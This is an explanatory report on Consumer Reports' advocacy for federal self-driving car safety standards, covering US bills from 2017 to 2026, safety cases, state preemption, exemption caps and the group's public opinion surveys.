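# Consumer Reports' advocacy on self-driving car legislation and federal safety standards

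## Consumer Reports, its methods and the law it wants to change

Consumer Reports (CR), a US nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, wants binding federal safety standards for self-driving cars and independent checks of manufacturers' claims that the cars are safe. It also wants companies to hand over detailed safety data, and wants states and cities to keep their power over how the cars operate on local streets. Consumer Reports (2026) put these demands to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards and orders recalls, in comments on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving.

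Consumer Reports (CR) agreed in its *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026) that autonomous vehicles (AVs) could improve safety and give older and disabled people more independence. But it objects to a federal law that takes the safety benefit for granted while the vehicles are, in its view, still at a developmental stage. Much of this position is ten years old. MacCleery (2016), in *Statement of Laura MacCleery*, told a House subcommittee on CR's behalf that companies should give their safety data to NHTSA and the public. She also wanted robust standards and enough money for NHTSA to assess automated systems independently.

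### The organization and its people

Striking workers founded Consumer Reports (CR) in 1936 as Consumers Union, according to CR's *Working for and With You*. The old name still appears in documents about self-driving cars. Guest (2012), in *From our president*, announced that the parent organization would take the name of its magazine, which more than 80% of US adults recognized. It would keep "Consumers Union" for its advocacy work because policymakers knew it by that name. CR later dropped the old name for advocacy too, according to Public Citizen's *Consumers Union is now Consumer Reports Advocacy*, and InfluenceWatch dates the change to 2018. A Consumers Union statement from 2017 and a CR statement from 2026 come from the same organization.

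CR counts five million members. When Consumer Reports (2017) announced that it had hired David Friedman to lead its policy work on cars and other products, it said it had more than 50 labs, an auto test center and a survey research center. Friedman had been deputy administrator and acting administrator of NHTSA, so in the year of the first SELF DRIVE Act, CR's lead advocate on cars had previously run the agency it wanted Congress to strengthen. Axios' *David Friedman* lists him as CR's vice president of advocacy and includes articles from 2018 and 2019, one of which argues that self-driving cars need new regulations.

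William Wallace, who directs safety advocacy, and Cooper Lohr, the senior policy analyst for transportation and safety, sign many of CR's later filings together. Wallace joined CR in 2014 after five years on the staff of the House of Representatives, mostly at the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Consumer Reports' *William Wallace*.

### How a new car reaches the road

NHTSA writes the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) that new cars must meet, but no federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA (2020) describes the standards as a minimum threshold of performance for a vehicle or part. Some standards are meant to help avoid a crash (brakes, lights, mirrors), and others to protect people during one (seat belts, roof strength) or afterwards (fuel systems that don't leak).

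The manufacturer then certifies that its own vehicle meets every applicable standard. NHTSA publishes the step-by-step test procedures its contractors use, and a manufacturer may follow them as a guide, but passing those tests does not guarantee compliance. Once certified, the car can go to dealers. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office, states that the agency issues no approval stickers, labels or certificates.

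The government checks vehicles after they go on sale. Each year the compliance office buys new vehicles from dealerships, so that it tests what a customer would get, and sends them to independent laboratories under contract. If a car appears to fail, the manufacturer can examine the vehicle, the instruments and the results. An agency engineer analyzes the data, and the office decides whether to open a formal investigation and press for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency must make an initial decision of noncompliance and hold a public hearing before it can issue a final decision.

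NHTSA can also act where no standard exists. It may require a recall if it finds a defect or an unreasonable safety risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Its investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the remedy, but many owners never bring the car in. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives a completion rate of 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014. Incomplete recalls should be less of a problem for robotaxis, since one company usually controls the fleet and can often fix software remotely, but the delay before a recall matters as much for robotaxis as for other cars.

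This system has a good record with ordinary cars. NHTSA estimates that its standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. The agency also argues that random testing gives manufacturers a strong incentive to police their own quality. That seems right, but the incentive depends on having a test, and automated driving mostly lacks one. The Congressional Research Service found no standardized way to evaluate the safety of today's more automated systems. It lists eleven NHTSA rulemakings on automation, of which NHTSA had finished one by March 2026, a 2022 rule that adapted crash protection standards to vehicles with automated driving.

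Most robotaxis so far have steering wheels and pedals, so they meet the existing standards. A company can certify such a car in the usual way and put it on the road without any federal test of how well it drives. CR objects to this gap in its Senate letter, which says manufacturers should not "grade their own homework." A car without those controls may need an exemption, which lets a company sell a limited number of vehicles that NHTSA has excused from one or more standards.

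### Who counts as the driver

How much the gap matters depends on how much of the driving a machine does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and NHTSA uses the same scale. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed together, but a human must supervise it at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving while it is engaged; SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term to Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when it reaches its limits. A Waymo robotaxi, at Level 4, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in the area and conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

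US law has long separated regulation of the car from regulation of its driver. The federal government regulates the vehicle, while states license drivers, write and enforce traffic laws, inspect cars and set the rules on insurance and liability. If a human driver fails to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, even while using BlueCruise, a police officer can ticket the driver. In a robotaxi, the same behavior comes from software that the developer wrote and installed in every car of the fleet. A state that demands better behavior around school buses is therefore regulating both driving, as it always has, and the performance of a company's product.

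Some industry groups want Congress to treat the automated driver as part of the vehicle and to broadly preempt, or displace, state rules. CR called this "a profound mistake" in its Senate letter, arguing that state and local officials deal directly with how AVs behave around schools and emergency crews. Wallace (2025), in *Remarks on Safety and Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, argued more narrowly that where no binding federal safety standard exists, communities and their elected officials should be able to decide.

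That is fairly close to current law. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, once an FMVSS is in effect, a state's standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance must be identical to it. Where NHTSA has set no standard, this provision leaves states free to set their own. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted legislation related to automated vehicles, with differing rules on permits, backup drivers and commercial service, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. The briefing cites experts who say this variation makes the technology harder to deploy in some states. CR accepts the variation and sees some value in it; Wallace asked Congress to leave room for state and local experiments.

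### How CR presses its case

Product testing sets CR apart from most advocacy groups. MacCleery told Congress that by 2016 CR's auto team had driven thousands of miles in cars that could steer within a lane and adjust their own speed. She used that experience to criticize Tesla for calling its driver assistance "Autopilot" and for failing at first to make sure that drivers kept their hands on the wheel. Wallace also pointed to CR's evaluations of Level 2 cars. Neither cited a CR test of a driverless car, which consumers could not buy at the time. CR has tested driver assistance itself, but on robotaxis it has to rely largely on what companies and regulators disclose. That may be part of the reason it pushes so hard for disclosure.

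Much of the remaining work consists of written responses to NHTSA's public notices. *Latest from Cooper Lohr* lists six sets of Consumer Reports comments to the agency between late February and late April 2026, three of them dated the same day. The comments can be very specific. When NHTSA proposed to change the windshield defrosting and wiping standards for automated vehicles without manual controls, Consumer Reports argued in *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking* that visibility would matter no less with a computer driving. Wallace, Lohr and Maddie McCarty, a senior automotive engineer, signed the May 2026 comments on crash reporting (Consumer Reports, 2026).

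CR also testifies at hearings, writes to committees, and uses the press when a decision is pending. Before the change of administration in 2025, Consumer Reports' *Next Transportation Secretary should improve—not scrap—vital car crash reporting program* called on incoming officials to keep NHTSA's crash-reporting order. CR sometimes acts with allies, as in February 2019, when it joined the Center for Auto Safety, a former NHTSA administrator and others in a petition against looser handling of exemption requests. NHTSA left the petition unanswered for more than a year and then denied it, according to Consumer Federation of America (2020), another of the petitioners. CR has also had a seat on a federal advisory committee, as Consumer Reports' *Kelly Funkhouser appointed to U.S. Department of Transportation's new advisory committee* announced.

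### What its surveys can show

Nearly all of CR's recent filings on AVs rely on two surveys. NORC at the University of Chicago conducted both surveys online and by phone with a nationally representative panel, and CR weighted the results to match the US adult population. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2024) covers 2,130 adults interviewed from December 6 to 16, 2024, with a margin of error of 2.59 percentage points. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) covers 2,228 adults interviewed from January 9 to 19, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.52 points.

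| Survey | Question, in condensed form | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Should safety standards for AVs be stricter than for traditional passenger vehicles, similar or less strict? | Stricter 68%, similar 18%, less strict 3%, unsure 11% |
| December 2024 | Do you support a "vision test" to ensure that AVs detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver? | Strongly support 59%, somewhat support 20%, neither 15%, oppose 6% |
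| December 2024 | Who should certify AVs for safety? | An independent organization 47%, the manufacturer 35%, unsure 18% |
| December 2024 | Should your local government keep the power to decide whether and how AVs may use local roads? | Yes 52%, no 21%, unsure 27% |
| January 2026 | Should companies have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators? | Yes 89%, no 3%, unsure 8% |

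Sampling error is too small to matter for gaps of this size, and the wording of the questions matters more. The question on strictness seems fair, because CR gave a reason for each end of the scale, the "potential risk of crashes" with a new technology and the prospect of fewer human errors. The "vision test" question is more one-sided. CR told respondents that safety advocates had proposed the test and what it would achieve, but mentioned no drawbacks or objections, so the combined 79% is probably close to the most support the idea could get. Before asking about local power, CR explained that some proposals would limit it and make it easier for robotaxi companies to expand. Even then, only about half said yes, and more than a quarter were unsure.

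Independent verification is among CR's central demands, but fewer than half of respondents chose it over the manufacturer's own certification. CR cited the other three December results in its February 2026 comments to NHTSA and its Senate letter, but left the certification result out of both.

The order of the questions may have raised the 89% support for mandatory reporting. Just before that question, respondents read that one company's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 20 times within a year, and 52% said such a company should stop operating until it could prove it had fixed the problem. Still, question order can hardly explain a margin of 89 to 3. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) for March asked 2,212 adults a related question. It left out the school bus story and gave both the companies' reason for keeping data private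 and the experts' reason for sharing it. After a collision, 59% wanted companies to have to give officials all their video and sensor data, and another 34% agreed provided that no personal information was exposed.

These polls are good evidence of what the public expects from regulators, which is relevant to a debate about law. Wallace argues that the technology will not fulfil its promise unless people trust the oversight. But the polls don't show how safe the cars are. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that only 5% of US adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, so most of CR's respondents were judging something they had never tried.

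Measuring safety takes crash counts, miles driven and a fair comparison with human drivers. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 review by Waymo that found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than with human drivers over roughly 7 million miles. The Service also warns that self-driving cars operate only in limited areas, and that frequent software updates make old mileage a weaker guide to the current version's safety. A survey respondent could accept Waymo's figure and still want stricter standards.

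## Judging the bills in Congress, 2017 to 2026

Congress has tried since 2017 to pass a law for self-driving cars. CR opposed all three main bills as written, though it never opposed the idea of a federal law. Each time, it saw merit in some provisions and asked for amendments. Its most persistent objection was that the bills would displace state law before NHTSA had set strong standards to replace it.

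### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017

In June 2017 a House subcommittee held a hearing on draft bills that led to the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388). Wallace (2017), in *Statement of William C. Wallace*, asked members to make clear that self-driving cars must significantly improve safety as well as mobility. He wanted exemptions only for equipment that software can fully replace, such as mirrors, and never for equipment that protects people in a crash. He also wanted NHTSA to be able to act immediately on defects that pose an imminent hazard, as the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission already could. CR was still asking for this authority in January 2026.

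Wallace also testified about cars already on sale. He argued that Level 2 and Level 3 systems can give drivers "a dangerously false sense of security" and asked Congress to extend a proposed window-sticker disclosure to Level 2 cars.

H.R. 3388 would have made companies submit safety assessment certifications to NHTSA and develop cybersecurity plans. Before the committee vote, Consumers Union welcomed both requirements in *CU fact sheet and letter on the SELF DRIVE Act*. It asked members to cut back the exemptions, speed up crash reporting and remove language that could undermine state control over how vehicles operate on public roads. It also found the privacy provisions weak, partly because they had an exception for encrypted data. Encryption doesn't protect drivers' privacy from a company that holds the key.

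These changes had not satisfied CR by the day of the House debate. Consumers Union wrote in *CU letter to the US House on the SELF DRIVE Act* that the bill was not "ready to become the law of the land." The House passed it anyway in September 2017, but it never became law. The Senate turned to its own bill.

### The AV START Act, 2017 to 2018

Senators John Thune and Gary Peters sponsored the AV START Act (S. 1885). In October 2017, CR asked the Senate Commerce Committee to vote no unless it amended the bill. Consumers Union's *CU letter to U.S. Senate Commerce Committee on S. 1885* credited the bill for requiring safety evaluation reports, but warned that it would invalidate state and local safety laws and exempt hundreds of thousands of cars, possibly millions, from federal standards.

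CR's other main objection was that the bill left out critical recommendations on partly automated (Level 2) cars from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot write rules. The NTSB had found that Tesla's Autopilot played a major role in a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. This was a large omission because Level 2 cars were the automated cars people could buy in 2017.

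The committee accepted 26 amendments by voice vote, including a lower cap on exemptions and changes to the preemption section. CR still thought the bill was not ready. Consumers Union (2018) urged senators in January not to rush it, and Friedman complained that companies were "competing to be the first, not the safest."

By December 2018 the sponsors wanted to pass the bill before Congress adjourned, and Senate staff had rewritten much of it. The staff's *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018) lists changes that meet several of CR's complaints:

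- Manufacturers of Level 2 cars would have to submit public safety reports, and NHTSA would collect crash information on those cars.
- States and cities would keep their traditional authority over how vehicles operate, including traffic law.
- Manufacturers would have to test whether their systems detect and respond to all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists.
- The Secretary of Transportation would have to begin rulemakings on new standards for each subject in the safety evaluation reports.

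Consumer Reports acknowledged some improvement, including more safety data, but in *Self-driving cars bill still falls short on safety*, Friedman said there was "no clear need for speed." The bill would still have let companies put thousands of vehicles on the road, and possibly millions, before anyone had shown them to be safe. The weak point in the redraft was the word "begin," because NHTSA can begin a rulemaking and leave it unfinished for years. Safety groups complained that the bill did not oblige the department to finalize a single minimum standard for self-driving systems.

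Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to a final government spending measure. CR was one of many opponents. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Defective Driverless Car Legislation Fails to Advance* (2018) is a joint statement with comments from CR, the Center for Auto Safety, the Consumer Federation of America and former NHTSA administrator Joan Claybrook. It thanks seven members of Congress by name, including Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey. Friedman also credited the lawmakers.

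It is less clear whether the bill's failure was a good result for CR. Friedman had warned that the bill could set the technology back for years because crashes would erode public trust, a prediction nobody can test now. But the failure also meant no Level 2 safety reports and no duty to start new rulemakings. On these points, the 2018 redraft offered CR more than the House bill of 2026 would, though the redraft would also have greatly increased exemptions.

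### Wallace's case for a smaller bill

Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell introduced similar legislation in 2020 and 2021, but neither attempt succeeded (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Safety groups remained opposed, and in July 2023 more than 20 of them asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee to block mass exemptions for AV manufacturers (Consumer Federation of America, 2023).

In 2025 Wallace told an industry symposium that earlier bills had failed because they touched "third rails," going further on preemption and exemptions than successful deployment required. He proposed instead a shorter bill that would fund and staff NHTSA properly and emphasize safety research, performance standards and timely enforcement, perhaps with pilot programs. He compared the oversight he wanted to that of aviation.

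This advice was partly tactical, since a bill without the two most divisive provisions should be easier to pass. It was also a lot to ask of the industry, which wanted a federal law largely because of those provisions. Both came back in January 2026, preemption in a new SELF DRIVE Act and a much higher exemption cap in the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Latta and Dingell together wrote the January discussion draft of the U.S. House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. It would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, before selling a self-driving vehicle. It would also create a national repository of crash data and limit what states could do.

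Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed the chance to work toward a federal framework, but told the subcommittee on January 13 that the draft raised "serious concerns." It asked for enforceable standards with independent validation, and urged members to substantially narrow or remove the preemption clause. Latta introduced the bill as H.R. 7390 on February 5. As introduced, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) included little of what CR had requested.

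| CR's concern in January | Discussion draft | Introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody independent checks the safety case | No independent check | Unchanged |
| NHTSA receives the safety case only if it asks | On request | Unchanged |
| Crash reporting is weaker than under NHTSA's current order | Reports due 20 days after a crash or 7 days after notice, whichever is later | 30 days or 10 days, and a police report alone no longer makes a crash reportable |
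| Preemption is too broad | Two bans on state law | Same two bans, with a new list of powers that states keep |
| Companies can force injured customers into arbitration | No provision | No provision |

The list of state powers was a real concession, but the bill moved away from CR's position on crash reporting. It also added a requirement that the Secretary recommend, within four years, any new standards that self-driving vehicles need, which falls well short of requiring the Secretary to write them.

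On February 10 the subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, though she expected an eventual bipartisan law. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Dingell (2026) called for strong oversight and a fully functioning NHTSA but gave no reason for withdrawing. Even the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed that the bill needed more time.

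Worries about preemption and limited data reporting drove the no votes. CR had raised both concerns, but so had others, so it would be hard to trace any single vote to CR's letter. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, described some of the proposals before the subcommittee as "anti-consumer gifts to industry." Unions also opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

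### What states would lose

The 2017 SELF DRIVE Act would have ended states' freedom to regulate the design, construction or performance of self-driving cars where NHTSA has set no standard. States could only have copied federal rules. CR called this a potential "regulatory vacuum."

In 2017, Wallace gave the example of CR's request that states ban the use of an automated driving system when a car's sensors have significant, unrepaired damage. Such a ban involves both traditional state powers and traditional federal ones, and Wallace could not tell whether the draft legislation would allow it.

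Under the 2026 bill, a state could not prohibit the sale or introduction of a self-driving vehicle if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes that the federal repository covers, though state agencies would get access to the federal data. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion and insurance, among other things, so a city could presumably still ticket a robotaxi for passing a stopped school bus.

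This is narrower than the 2017 version, and CR's complaint about breadth fits the January draft better than the introduced bill. Operating permits remain a problem because the bill does not mention them. A company could argue that a state that refuses one is prohibiting its vehicle "in part," which the bill forbids, and courts would probably have to decide.

CR's stronger argument is about what triggers preemption. Since 2017, CR has said that Congress should displace state law only where NHTSA has set strong standards. Under H.R. 7390, a state would lose its power to keep a vehicle off the market as soon as the company had developed its own safety case, even if NHTSA had never asked to see it. The bill would require NHTSA to issue a safety standard by September 2027, but that standard would require manufacturers to complete a safety case and hand it over on request, not to meet a set level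 of driving performance.

Supporters reply that differing state laws slow down a technology that could save lives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record* (2026) backed the draft as a way to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations." Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, argued that AVs would save lives by reducing human error. If he is right, each year of delay leads to avoidable deaths, and CR itself points out that more than 100 people a day die on US roads. According to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026), Latta presented his bill as a way to fill gaps in safety rules.

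Local politics provides some evidence for the supporters' view. In November 2026, a bill to allow AV deployment in Washington, D.C., stalled in a council committee. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about lost jobs as well as public safety. CR defends local authority mainly on safety grounds, but a city can also use that authority to protect drivers' jobs, and its residents may then wait longer for a safer ride.

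The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports national standards, which CR also wants, but it doesn't show that Congress should preempt those laws before the standards exist. Robotaxi companies have expanded into several cities under the existing state laws, so the patchwork has at most slowed them. Local officials have also faced problems that federal rules did not cover. At the January hearing, Representative Lori Trahan pointed to a blackout in San Francisco that darkened traffic signals and left some Waymo vehicles blocking the road.

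A federal rule could address that kind of problem nationwide. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, with support from San Francisco leaders, introduced a bill for national standards that would keep AVs from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Setting a federal standard for a known problem before preempting state law on that subject would come close to what CR has asked for.

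### Access to the courts

Under both 2026 versions of the SELF DRIVE Act, complying with the law does not exempt a company from common-law liability, so an injured person could in principle still sue. But a passenger who accepts a robotaxi company's terms of service may be agreeing to forced arbitration, in which a private forum decides the dispute. CR objects that many basic legal protections do not apply in arbitration and that the company often has an unfair advantage. In January 2026, CR asked Congress to ban forced arbitration in mobility services and across the auto industry.

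The 2018 redraft of the AV START Act partly met CR's request for access to the courts. It would have limited arbitration clauses in cases of death or bodily injury until a federal safety standard relevant to the claim was in effect. CR's condition on preemption follows the same reasoning, that people should keep their other means of protection while regulators have set no standard. The Center for Auto Safety also demanded access to the courts that year.

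In the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) takes the opposite view of litigation, arguing that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is an industry that profits when people get hurt in crashes. Lawyers do have a financial interest in keeping lawsuits available, and more lawsuits would raise companies' costs. But neither fact settles whether a passenger should give up the right to sue by accepting an app's terms, particularly when no federal agency has approved the vehicle.

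### Accessibility and the disability groups

Consumer Reports wants any federal framework to require accessibility. In its February 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, it argued that the market alone would not guarantee vehicles that wheelchair users or people with sensory impairments can use. H.R. 7390 lists accessibility among its purposes but does not require it.

Some disability groups have given more priority to getting AVs onto the road. In its Senate testimony, AVIA (2026), the self-driving industry's trade association, named the National Federation of the Blind and United Spinal Association alongside industry groups and referred to the coalition United for Autonomy. United for Autonomy (2026) wrote to House leaders in January to support progress on the SELF DRIVE draft, saying it would help millions of Americans benefit from AVs.

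The two positions are compatible, but they set different priorities. Faster deployment could help a blind passenger a lot right away, since they could use an ordinary robotaxi with an accessible app. Someone who cannot leave a power wheelchair cannot use a sedan without a ramp, so they depend on the kind of mandate that CR proposes.

United Spinal also supported the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act in a letter listed among the documents for a May 2026 committee meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amended *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on automated wheelchair securement. Automated securement matters more in a robotaxi than in a taxi because there is no driver to fasten the straps.

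### The bills that moved in 2026

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) did much better than the SELF DRIVE Act. The full House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 48 to 1 on May 21, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* (2026). In January CR had supported much of the bill but opposed its expansion of exemptions. In May Consumer Reports (2026) applauded the committee's vote and praised measures mostly about conventional cars, including requirements for mechanical door releases that work when electronic latches fail and for automatic emergency braking that responds to cyclists and motorcyclists. CR did not mention exemptions in its announcement.

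One of these measures, which goes back to Wallace's 2017 testimony, directs the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive marketing of driving automation. In support, CR cited a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 53% of GM Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as fully self-driving. CR has made more progress in Congress on Level 2 cars than on robotaxis, perhaps because a rule against misleading names doesn't cause a dispute over state power.

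A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), covers self-driving trucks and buses. The five-year, $580 billion transportation bill passed the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee 62 to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. A human operator would have to be on board when a vehicle carries mainly children or placarded hazardous materials. Existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws would also apply to automated trucks, so states would give up less under this bill than under the SELF DRIVE Act. CR criticized the bill in May over road funding, including a proposed annual fee for owners of electric vehicles.

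As of June 17, 2026, Congress had not finished work on these bills, according to Peters and colleagues. House leaders planned to combine the truck bill with the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which contained no major AV provisions, and a floor vote was possible in June or July. The Energy and Commerce Committee had reached no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, but its leaders still hoped to add it to the final package. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill for both cars and trucks, with no clear date. CR had asked both chambers to pass the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act's safety provisions separately if the larger package stalled. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

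## Proof of safety before deployment: standards, safety cases and exemptions

CR wants a company to meet binding performance standards and let an outside party check the evidence before its AVs carry the public. H.R. 7390 relies mainly on the safety case instead, and would not require anyone outside the company to read it.

### What goes into a safety case

In a safety case, a company makes a claim (for example, that its car will stop for pedestrians anywhere in its service area) and supports it with an argument and evidence such as test results. H.R. 7390, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system (ADS). The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury."

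The company would have to describe its hardware and software, including sensors and backup systems, and the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it designed the system for. It would also have to provide its hazard analysis, its assessment of the system's performance, and an explanation of how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. These include responding to pedestrians, emergency crews and school buses, obeying state and local traffic law, and stopping safely when the system cannot continue.

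The list is sensible, but each company would judge its own system against "the acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer." One company might tolerate one missed pedestrian in every 10,000 simulated encounters and another only one in a million, and both could produce a complete safety case. The bill allows NHTSA to set objective content requirements and define the competencies more precisely, which could narrow this gap, but it does not require the agency to do either.

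The January discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives listed some optional contents for the safety case, such as how the company checks software updates before release and learns from near-misses. The introduced bill dropped them. By contrast, the draft United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to maintain both a safety case and a safety management system, the company's internal process for finding and controlling risks. Consumer Reports praised this requirement, reasoning that driving software keeps changing, so a document written once goes out of date. H.R. 7390 does call for a safety case for each "version," but its list of definitions doesn't include that word, so it's unclear whether a routine update would count.

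### Who would check it

Consumer Reports objected in January that companies could apparently certify their own safety cases without publishing them. NHTSA could in principle request every one, but effective oversight would depend largely on whether it had the staff to read them. CR calls the agency "significantly underfunded." The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), the text of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act prepared for the May committee vote, would authorize $218 million for vehicle safety work in 2027 and about $237 million in 2031. That growth of roughly 2% a year leaves little room for a new team of software reviewers.

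In its February comments, CR suggested that NHTSA could evaluate the safety cases itself or require independent experts to verify and validate the system. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that a system built to that specification is safe on real streets. CR would accept other methods, as long as safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations."

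Both suggestions have drawbacks. Review by NHTSA would put a public agency in charge, but an understaffed agency could take a long time. Outside experts could handle more cases, but they would have a reason to please a manufacturer that chose and paid them. CR does not specify in its comments who would choose and pay the experts. For outside review to work, NHTSA would probably need to accredit the reviewers and perhaps assign them.

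Consumer Reports (CR) wants enforceable performance standards even if there is a good review system. In its February letter to the Senate committee, CR called for these standards whether or not Congress builds its framework around safety cases. In its comments to NHTSA, CR also said that completing a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from any current or future standard.

Standards and safety cases are worth having together because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A company writes its own safety case, while a standard applies to every company, and NHTSA can buy a car and test whether it complies. But a fixed test covers only a few situations, and a company can tune its software to pass. A safety case can cover the much larger range of situations that test tracks don't reproduce.

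### The competent and careful driver

The draft UN regulation would require an ADS to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver." Consumer Reports accepts the comparison as a starting point but says it is not enough by itself. Manufacturers need objective criteria to certify against, and NHTSA needs them to assess compliance if questions arise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at night, 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 mph. With hard braking on dry pavement (0.7 g), the car needs about 76 feet to stop, plus about 59 feet for every second before the brakes engage. A driver who reacts in 1 second stops after 135 feet and misses the pedestrian, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs 164 feet and hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph. Both reaction times are plausible for a sober, attentive person. If a robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 17 mph, the UN wording alone doesn't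 determine whether it has failed.

"Careful" is ambiguous too. A careful driver might have slowed to 30 mph on a dark street, and could stop in about 109 feet even with the slower reaction. Software might react in half a second, but a car going 40 mph would still hit someone in dark clothing at about 11 mph if its sensors didn't detect them until they were 100 feet away.

A measurable criterion would specify the car's speed, the lighting, the pedestrian's clothing and path, the number of test runs and the result that counts as a pass. Regulators can write rules like this, as NHTSA did with its standard for automatic emergency braking, which includes pedestrian detection. Consumer Reports welcomed the standard but wanted it to cover cyclists and motorcyclists too.

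The UN draft also requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risks, which is close to the test in H.R. 7390. CR points out that in the United States, NHTSA decides what counts as unreasonable mainly through its defect and noncompliance powers. Those decisions usually come after the cars are on the road, so the phrase gives a company little guidance before launch.

The House truck bill has a clearer benchmark, the safety of a human-driven vehicle. But manufacturers would certify their own compliance, and the provisions would not cover most robotaxis, as Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains.

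### Exemptions and their caps

Current law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year, after making certain findings about safety and the public interest. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, got the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

| Law or bill | Yearly cap per manufacturer |
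|---|---|
| Current law | 2,500 |
| SELF DRIVE Act, as the House passed it in 2017 | 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second, 100,000 in the third and fourth |
| AV START Act, as the Senate committee approved it in 2017 | 15,000 in the first year, 40,000 in the second, 80,000 from the third |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, January 2026 draft | 90,000 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, May 2026 substitute | No section on general exemptions, so 2,500 would remain |

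The January 2026 proposal was a 36-fold increase. Consumer Reports objected even more strongly to a provision that would automatically grant an exemption if NHTSA did not decide within a year. Companies can reasonably want a deadline, since they cannot plan production around an open-ended review, but under this provision an agency that fell behind would be approving cars it had not finished reviewing. This could plausibly happen, since NHTSA once took more than a year to answer a petition that CR had joined.

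In February the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee still described "significant reforms" to the exemption process in *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). By May the expansion was apparently gone. The substitute's table of contents lists no section on general exemptions, and Peters and colleagues found no major AV provisions in what the committee passed. That probably explains why CR could applaud the bill without mentioning exemptions.

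The substitute kept one smaller provision, which extends an existing exception for test vehicles to motor vehicle equipment. CR had asked for narrow limits and rigorous oversight so that companies could not use testing to get around the standards, but the section adds neither.

CR also objects to one of the legal grounds for an exemption, that a vehicle's "overall safety level" at least equals that of nonexempt vehicles. It thinks NHTSA can compare a new feature with the individual standard it replaces, but cannot realistically reach an impartial, widely accepted judgment about overall safety. For example, a robotaxi might crash half as often as an ordinary car but be twice as likely to injure someone in each crash. The total number of injuries would be the same, but more of them might fall on passengers and fewer on pedestrians, so whether the two vehicles are equally safe is partly a question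 of values.

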